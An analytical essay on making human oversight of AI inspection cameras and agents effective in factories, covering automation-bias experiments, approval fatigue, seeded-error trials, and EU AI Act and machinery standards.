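In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and how the media covered them. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest an automated system may absorb the blame for an accident despite having had little control. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and the safety driver in an Uber test car. Such cases show that misplaced blame occurs, but not how often, because famous accidents are not a random sample.

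The same could happen with Camera A. If a cracked bracket ends up in a car, the log may show the badge number of the operator on duty, even though nothing prompted that operator to look at the bracket.

Gaube and colleagues cite Green (2022) for the point that people sometimes cannot provide effective oversight. Green wrote about policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that if people can't do this, such a policy makes a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it. This conclusion is only as strong as the evidence that people can't do the particular job, so experiments with factory inspection matter a great deal.

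### Circuit boards at Siemens

The most useful of these studies took place in June and July 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues describe it in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. All 56 available workers on one shift took part. The analysis covers 48 of them, because six ran out of time and the researchers excluded two who had approved every board. Critics of oversight worry about this behaviour, but the conclusions held when the researchers included those two.

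Each worker judged 200 pictures of circuit boards in at most 35 minutes. Twenty-eight of the boards had defects, such as a missing component. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from the AI, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. One group, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas. Workers with heat maps found 93.0% of the defective boards, and those without them found 82.0%. Both groups took about five seconds per picture.

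The AI alone was right about 195 boards and wrong about five. Combined with the published percentages, this gives the average number of errors per worker:

| | Right AI verdicts overruled | Wrong AI verdicts corrected | Errors in 200 boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | – | 5 |
| Worker with score | 12.7 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| Worker with score and heat map | 2.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

Workers who saw only the score trusted the AI too little. They corrected most of its errors but added almost 13 of their own, so the plant would have done better using the AI alone. The heat map helped mainly by preventing needless overrides, and only slightly by helping workers catch the AI's mistakes.

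Workers with heat maps did less well on missed defects. They missed about two of the 28 defective boards, as many as the AI alone, but mostly different ones. They caught nearly every defect the AI had missed but approved almost two boards that it had correctly flagged. If workers had been allowed to reject additional boards but not to approve flagged ones, hardly any defects would have got through. However, three good boards that the AI had wrongly flagged would have been rejected, plus any that workers rejected by mistake. This rule is promising for Camera A, but the AI missed only two defective boards, and both may have been easy for a person to spot.

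The experiment also provides little evidence about vigilance, because participants had little opportunity to grow inattentive. They judged pictures for around 17 minutes, at five seconds each, and 14% of the boards were defective, or about one every 35 seconds, compared with 1% of Camera A's brackets.

Senoner and colleagues repeated the task online with people who had no factory experience. Heat maps raised their detection rate by 11.3 percentage points, almost exactly as much as for the Siemens workers. This suggests the maps helped mostly by showing people where to look, and less by letting them apply expert knowledge.

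A parallel experiment with 113 radiologists and 50 chest X-rays had a more worrying result. Its AI was weaker and misjudged five of the images. Radiologists who saw heat maps accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts than those who did not (82.1% against 72.4%), but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). Both groups found 90.4% of the cases with lung lesions, while the AI alone found 71.4%. Specialists can therefore improve a lot on a weak system, but a heat map does not always help them notice its errors.

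### When the mark is in the wrong place

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested what happens when the highlighted area is wrong. They ran two laboratory experiments in Dresden, each with 30 volunteers from a university pool. Participants had five seconds to decide whether any of the 81 chocolate bars in a picture of a mould was faulty. Before each picture, a message gave the verdict of a simulated AI. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. Simulating the AI let the researchers control how it failed, and they made 30% of its verdicts or boxes wrong.

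In the second experiment, the only fault was a small fracture. When the box was in the right place, the error rate was 1.9%, compared with 32.7% when people saw only the verdict. But when the box marked a sound bar and the fracture was elsewhere, the error rate rose from 29.3% to 54.1%. Over all trials, the boxes cut the error rate by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

Eye tracking helped explain the errors. With a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6 searching the rest of the mould, and looked at the fracture in 54% of trials instead of 75%. They checked the box, found nothing wrong and often stopped searching too soon. Stopping early did no harm when the mould had no fault. For Camera A, a mark on a drop of oil may therefore help the operator dismiss a false alarm, but it may also distract them from a crack at the other end of the bracket.

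When the AI wrongly declared a mould sound, people missed 43% of the fractures without boxes and 51% with them, a difference that chance could explain. They missed this many even though they examined every picture and two-thirds of the moulds contained a fault. An operator who rechecks parts the camera has passed will find faults even harder to spot, because so few of those parts are defective.

The results from Zug and Dresden are compatible. The Siemens workers had 13.8 years of experience on average and a much more accurate AI, while the Dresden volunteers faced frequent errors and a strict time limit. Heat maps seem to help as long as they usually mark the right place, so a plant should measure how often its maps are right before relying on them.

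In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll studied the less clear-cut decision of whether to keep or discard chocolate with a visible fault. Heat maps had no overall effect, but they made people discard more chocolate with large, inconspicuous faults and less with small, conspicuous ones only when people relied on the map without inspecting the original picture.

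In a task other than inspection, *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that visual explanations did not significantly help people rely on the AI when it was right and disregard it when it was wrong. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations improved performance overall, though the effect depended on the task and the user. In the paper's own experiment, 128 people saw heat maps and similar displays with and without text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Neither figure measures whether people made better decisions, and more trust would do harm when the AI's verdict is wrong.

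### Six operators at a brewery

Interviews and workshops can show whether experiments measure performance on the right task. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Ethical AI-Enabled Human-Robot Interaction in Manufacturing* (Bathaei Javareshk, Eimontaite and colleagues, 2025) reports a study led from Cranfield University that used both. In the workshops, six operators who handle powder for brewing beer described their current work and designed a future version with robots. Five operators and one safety manager also gave interviews about safety monitoring.

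The operators talked about lifting heavy sacks, breathing dust and possibly using the wrong material. They wanted robots that could detect a jammed sack, and sensors or cameras that would let them follow the work without standing beside it. They considered the training on robots insufficient. They also asked for fences and detection sensors because forklifts use the same area. The safety manager's concerns included detection errors and missing operating procedures.

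Workshops are a good way to find hazards and needs that an engineer might overlook. For example, a supplier of Camera B might never think to test it around airborne dust or a passing forklift. Workshops can also show that an interface makes no sense to the people who will use it.

The six operators' opinions can't show whether an operator would notice a detection error, how long that would take, or whether more training would help. The operators were partly judging a system that did not yet exist, and six people at one company cannot represent brewery workers in general. Asking operators what they want also doesn't show whether they could use it well. Their wish for remote monitoring is reasonable, but vigilance studies suggest that people would be poor at watching a monitoring screen for long.

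### What could make oversight work better

Designers can avoid some of these problems by first deciding whether a person or an automatic function should act. This reply has the strongest support because it depends mostly on reaction times and distances. Bainbridge held that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that a process should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Camera B's protective stop clearly needs to be automatic.

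Where people judge parts, they can do so before they see the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that having a person and the AI judge separately, with a tie-breaker for disagreements, was more accurate overall than giving people AI advice. A plant can also divide a decision into smaller questions, such as "Does this line reach the edge?" instead of "Do you agree with the camera?" In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered such subtasks without seeing the model's answers did not show the one-sided pattern of those who saw them. Both results support designing tasks in these ways, but neither comes from a production line, and separate judgements take more working time.

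The case for fewer and better alarms rests mainly on reasoning and experience. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, and recommended analysing alarms before displaying them. A 1980 experiment by Ephrath, which Bainbridge cites, supports removing unnecessary checks. Performance got worse with computer help because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

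Seeded test cases, such as the cracked brackets in a challenge test, make rare events more frequent. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would then stop trusting the computer. That is a good reason not to make Camera A give false verdicts on purpose, but cracked test brackets do not make the camera fail. The plant can tell operators that test parts will be on the belt without saying when.

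The evidence that seeding keeps people alert is indirect, since it comes from vigilance studies of displays where little happens. Seeding is more clearly useful for measuring how well operators find cracks, but an operator who finds 90% of the test cracks may find a smaller share of the real ones, because real ones are rarer.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating operators and training them to recognise fatigue. The half-hour figure makes rotation plausible, but it does not show which schedule would work in a plant. Moving an operator from one screen to another also does not maintain manual skill. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, which would address both fatigue and the loss of skill. At Camera A, operators could spend 20 minutes inspecting brackets without seeing the camera's verdicts, followed by a gauge check of their results.

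### Approving forty steps

Language models make oversight harder because their output may be a long explanation or a chain of actions. The troubleshooting assistant that Jadhav and colleagues describe is meant for less experienced staff and for customers, who need its help most but cannot always judge whether an answer is correct or complete. The designers had experts review the facts beforehand and limited the assistant's actions to predefined ones, such as creating a service ticket or searching for a document.

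An agent can do more on its own, and often asks a person to approve its steps. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who receive repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite research on experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This evidence comes from software, so it may not apply fully to plants, where a technician can check an agent's claims against a pressure gauge. But a mistake on a production line can also have consequences sooner than one in a programming project.

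Suppose a maintenance agent investigates a vibration alert on a press. It reads the logs, compares measurements, names a probable cause, orders a bearing, moves two jobs to another press and lowers the speed, in 40 steps altogether. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the whole chain is right is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

An overseer who catches and corrects half of the errors raises this to

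0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 82%

Almost one chain in five would still contain an error after the overseer had answered 40 requests. Since 99% of those requests should be approved, the overseer is again watching for rare events. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but also gives the overseer less practice at finding them. Bainbridge saw it as perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

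It would be better to let the agent read and compare data freely, and to require approval only for steps that cost money or affect a machine, which in this example are the order, the moved jobs and the new speed. Each request could show the relevant measurements and whether the step is reversible. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' proposal for "strategic points of friction", places where the software is designed to make people pause. The press also needs a fixed speed limit that the agent cannot change, even with approval.

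Mitchell and colleagues warn that approvals, like hurried confirmations at Camera A, can start a feedback loop. For example, forty quick approvals by a tired technician could all become training examples.

### A better job at Camera A

For Camera A, the evidence supports giving the operator fewer decisions and more time for each. The plant should send only doubtful parts to a person, at a pace that person can control, and leave continuous monitoring to automatic alarms.

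The Siemens experiment supports showing a heat map for doubtful parts, and the Dresden experiments are a good reason to show the plain picture first. This order still needs a test on the line, because the maps at Siemens helped without being delayed. If the marked spot turns out to be harmless, the operator should also search the rest of the bracket.

Operators should be able to reject any bracket on sight, but should need a gauge measurement to pass one that the camera has confidently rejected. The Siemens figures support this rule, although they include only two defects that the AI missed.

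To find defective brackets that the camera passed, the operator should inspect a random sample of passed brackets, mixed with rejected ones and known cracked ones, without seeing the camera's verdicts. This keeps the operator's judgements independent and provides regular practice. Sessions should last well under half an hour, and the operator has to keep the results for the random sample separate from those for the added brackets.

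The plant should count both the errors that operators correct and those they introduce. It should also record which defects operators have a realistic chance of finding, so that signing a shift log does not make them responsible for the rest. If overrides add more errors than they remove, as they did for the Siemens workers who saw only a score, the plant should change the screen or the task before it blames the operator.

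## How makers show that oversight works

An auditor can confirm within a minute that Camera A's screen has a button for sending a good bracket back to the belt. Checking whether operators press it for the right brackets takes much longer, because that also depends on the operators, the pace of the line and the kinds of mistakes the camera makes. Article 14 of the AI Act requires both an interface and people who can use it to oversee the system effectively.

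### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test human oversight. With a checklist, an auditor turns the legal requirements into items to tick, such as whether there is a stop button or whether the overseer is adequately trained. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly.

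Checklists are cheap and familiar from other audits, but a company can tick every item without reducing any risk. No checklist can be exhaustive either, because each item can always be more specific. "Adequate training" might become a list of skills, and a fair workload might become a maximum number of minutes at the screen. Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they need people trained in psychology or human–computer interaction, and the result from one workplace may not hold in another. A maker also has to decide whether to repeat them after every software update or change of staff.

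Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. That trigger is too weak because it misses the worst case, where the checklist has ten clear ticks but the operator confirms everything. The severity of the possible harm would be a better trigger.

Their paper is a position paper and tests neither method. They worry that some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against, with fairness as the main example. This matters less in a factory than elsewhere, because a bracket is either cracked or not, and somebody can check with a gauge.

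### Ten lines for Camera A

The law doesn't require either method for Camera A, which is not high-risk, but the camera is simple enough to show what each would find. A checklist might read:

1. The screen shows the model version and the reject threshold.
2. The screen shows the reject rate beside its expected range.
3. The operator can return a good bracket to the belt beyond the camera.
4. The operator can remove a bracket that the camera has passed.
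5. The stop control halts the belt as well as the software.
6. Every shift has a named overseer.
7. The overseer has had training on the camera's known weaknesses and on automation bias.
8. The overseer may stop the line without asking a superior.
9. The rota limits inspection sessions to 20 minutes.
10. The log records both the camera's verdict and the operator's.

An auditor could complete the ten-line list in a morning, and a "no" on any line would be a good reason to fix something. The auditor would find a night shift without an overseer, for example, which an experiment on day-shift volunteers would miss. Ten "yes" answers are much weaker evidence that oversight works. The seventh line would get a "yes" for an operator who took the course but still can't tell a crack from a scratch.

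### A trial with seeded errors

Suppose the plant sends operators 400 doubtful brackets a day, and the supplier has designed a new screen for judging them, with a heat map and pictures of similar parts. The baseline is the old screen, which shows only the picture and the verdict. In the trial, each operator spends 20 minutes judging 200 brackets, at six seconds each. Ten of the 200 are seeded errors, cracked brackets that the camera has classified as good. These should be real past mistakes, because an obvious crack with a false label would be too easy to spot.

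The number of seeded errors depends on how large an improvement the trial has to be able to detect. If operators find 60% of the errors with the old screen and the supplier hopes for 80% with the new one, the usual formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79

judgements of seeded errors for each screen. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 stand for a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of seeing a real one. For an improvement from 60% to only 70%, n would be about 353.

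The formula treats all judgements as independent, but a careful operator will find most of the ten errors and a tired one will miss several. If the correlation between one operator's judgements is 0.1, the plant needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgements, or about 150, which means 15 operators for each screen. Giving each operator 20 seeded errors instead of ten would reduce this only to 12 operators, so adding operators helps more than adding brackets. The same 15 operators can also try both screens, in random order and with different brackets.

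A better screen may still not be good enough, so the trial also needs a pass mark. Camera A lets five cracked brackets through on a normal day. Suppose four of them are among the doubtful brackets that operators now review, and the plant has promised its customer an average of no more than two escapes a day. The fifth never reaches an operator, so operators can miss only one of the other four, which makes the pass mark 75%.

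Operators who score exactly 75% in the trial have not shown that they meet it, because they may have been lucky. The 150 judgements are worth about 79 independent ones, so to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 75%, the plant would need to observe

0.75 + 1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 79) ≈ 83%

If the true rate is 80%, the new screen meets the promise to the customer but would pass this test only about a quarter of the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, the test would need about 440 independent judgements, or 84 operators judging ten errors each. Hardly any plant has 84 people who know the same camera, which supports the complaint about cost.

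The test needs a second score for false alarms, because an operator who rejects every bracket finds all ten seeded errors. If a missed cracked bracket costs €200 and a scrapped good one costs €2, finding three cracked brackets a day saves €600. Scrapping 300 good ones a day would cancel that saving, even before counting wages.

Makers also need to justify the share of seeded errors. In the trial, one bracket in 20 is a seeded error, but on the line only four of the 400 doubtful brackets are errors, or one in 100. People tend to miss more faults when faults are rare, so the trial probably makes the screen look more effective than it is. To meet ten errors at the line's rate, each operator would have to judge 1,000 brackets, which would take five sessions instead of one.

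A supplier with many customers can spread the cost by running one large trial across several plants. Each plant can then run a small trial to check whether its lighting, brackets and shifts make the result much worse. This division of labour matters because the supplier can redesign the screen but can't shorten a plant's shifts. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the split of responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer as asymmetric.

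Camera B needs a different trial, because nobody approves its outputs. With the robot's power locked off, the supplier could stage a failed dummy test, a glove over the lens, or a frozen picture, and count how many operators refuse to start the robot. Asking operators to spot someone on the screen whom the camera missed and stop the arm in time would test something the design shouldn't rely on.

### What the Spanish guide adds

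Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, comes close to recommending such a trial. Its guide to Article 14 describes a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds and the employer uses before the system goes into service and again in training. In AESIA's example, the software proposes a wrong insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor passes by noticing the error, marking it and entering the correct dose. This is a stricter test than pressing "reject". For Camera A, the equivalent would be pointing to the crack. The guide also recommends evaluating whether people have absorbed their training, especially when a new version of the data or the model arrives.

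However, the guide gives no number of errors, baseline or pass mark, so a company that tested one doctor with one wrong output could say it had followed the advice. Its documentation list has 32 entries, most of them requirement documents and manuals. The only entry on forced errors is for manuals describing the function, and none is expressly for the results. A maker who follows the guide should add a document that records the number of operators, the errors they faced and the share they found.

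The guide is dated 10 December 2025, and AESIA said it would update the guide once the amendments to the AI Act passed. Following the guide gives no presumption of conformity.

### Self-assessment, notified bodies and Article 20(10)

The legal route determines who looks at this evidence before the sale. In a self-assessment, nobody outside the company does, and an authority may see it only after an accident or a complaint. If the route involves a notified body, that body reads the evidence before the sale and can ask for more. It is still unclear what a notified body would accept as proof of effective oversight, and without a standard, two such bodies could reasonably ask for different things.

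The supplier of software that assigns tasks by workers' past speed will assess it without an outside body, because among the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently call for one. How Camera B is assessed depends on which list in the Machinery Regulation covers it. The July amendments let existing notified bodies assess the AI in a high-risk furnace optimiser covered by the law on pressure equipment, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, half a year before the rules for such products apply, so these bodies will probably need a designation under the AI Act by then. The European Union's new list of codes for such designations has none for machinery, so any check that a body assessing Camera B understands learned models falls under the Machinery Regulation's own designation rules.

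The new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation temporarily lets machine manufacturers rely on AI Act standards. A high-risk AI system that complies with the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications under the AI Act is presumed to meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. This presumption lasts until machinery standards for such systems are cited in the Official Journal or the Commission adopts common specifications for them.

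The presumption covers only the requirements for high-risk AI, so meeting an AI standard on oversight does not establish whether Camera B's robot stops within the required distance. If Camera B is not high-risk, because the manufacturer built it into the robot, it does not benefit from Article 20(10).

Under a literal reading of the article, the first machinery standard on any aspect of high-risk AI, such as logging, could end the presumption for oversight too. It would make more sense for the presumption to lapse subject by subject. The article also doesn't mention the choice of assessment procedure, and it is uncertain whether AI Act standards count towards the harmonised standards that let a manufacturer assess a listed machine itself. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body before relying on AI Act standards for this.

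### The state of the standards

CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, set up JTC 21, the committee that writes the European AI standards, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the committee's draft on human oversight was still part of a longer document that also covered logging and transparency. The committee has since split that document, and oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

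Judging by its table of contents, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) fits factories fairly well. It has clauses on the time available for a reaction, on overload, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, as with Camera B. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. Another clause is called "Testing for automation bias", so makers may have to do more than declare that operators are aware of it. That clause takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for sample sizes and pass marks. The draft is not specific to any sector, and its annex on legal requirements refers to the AI Act, not to the Machinery Regulation.

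The international bodies ISO and IEC are working on guidance on human oversight and a series on AI in functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. The series matters more for Camera B. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed both the guidance and the series as under development in July.

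| Document | Subject | State in 2026 | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for the AI Act | Approved 11 June | Only once cited |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, German comments closed 7 October | Only once finished and cited |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Under development in July | None as a draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Functional safety and AI | Under development in July | None as a draft |
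| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Published in 2023 | None, not intended for citation under the AI Act |

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to be approved. It failed its first vote in January and drew 1,288 comments before the national members approved it in June. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), then marked it "Not Harmonized". Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) explained in July that the Commission still had to harmonise the standards after publication. None had been cited in the Official Journal by then, so a manufacturer who wants to rely on EN 18286 should check whether it has been cited since. The standard on human oversight is still a draft, which the Official Journal can't cite, so Article 20(10) gives Camera B's supplier no presumption of conformity on human oversight yet.

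The oversight standard might arrive quickly. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on AI standards that do well in the public enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. They called this measure exceptional and temporary. If the oversight draft takes that route, a request for a proper test of automation bias could be left until the second edition, while makers would already have the presumption of conformity under the first.

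### Who decides how much is enough

How to count missed cracks is a technical matter, but whether operators may miss one in four is a question of value. So are how long someone may have to watch a screen and how much risk a supplier may leave for the employer to manage. Critics object that standards committees settle these questions with few workers' representatives taking part.

CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, includes the unions' view, contributed by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for all its standards work, from face masks to AI, and about 14 to 17 experts on technical committees. It calls the system "pay to play", because a company that helps write a standard can earn the cost back by selling products and a union can't. The votes belong to 34 national standards bodies,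 and ETUC doesn't have enough experts to assign one to lobby each body. It can attach a formal opinion to a draft, but says this right has "limited teeth".

CEN and CENELEC reply that unions have access to the working documents, can join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts, and can comment at each public stage. Unions can also give a formal opinion, which ordinary experts can't, and all voters see it while the ballot is open. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes how an ETUC task force used this access to send joint comments on two AI drafts. ETUC is happy with its automatic place on European committees but doesn't have one at ISO, which is a good reason to watch the international guidance on oversight more closely than the European draft.

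The reply addresses access but not influence. According to the same slides, an opinion doesn't affect the outcome of the vote, and a seat in a working group is of little use to an organisation with nobody to send. More money for union experts would help more than another right to comment.

Some would rather keep such questions out of standards altogether. The EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, calls for more union participation but says standards must not regulate working conditions. ETUC likewise holds that some subjects belong in negotiations between employers and unions, and gives ISO projects on workforce allocation and performance management as examples. But oversight depends on session length, staffing and pace, which are working conditions. A standard that avoided them would have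 to concentrate on screens and buttons, which are the easiest to put on a checklist.

In a workable division, the standard would prescribe how to run a trial and report its results, including session length and the number of errors missed. The law would set the minimum where people could get hurt. Above that, the employer and the works council could use the supplier's figures to agree on the pass mark and the rota.
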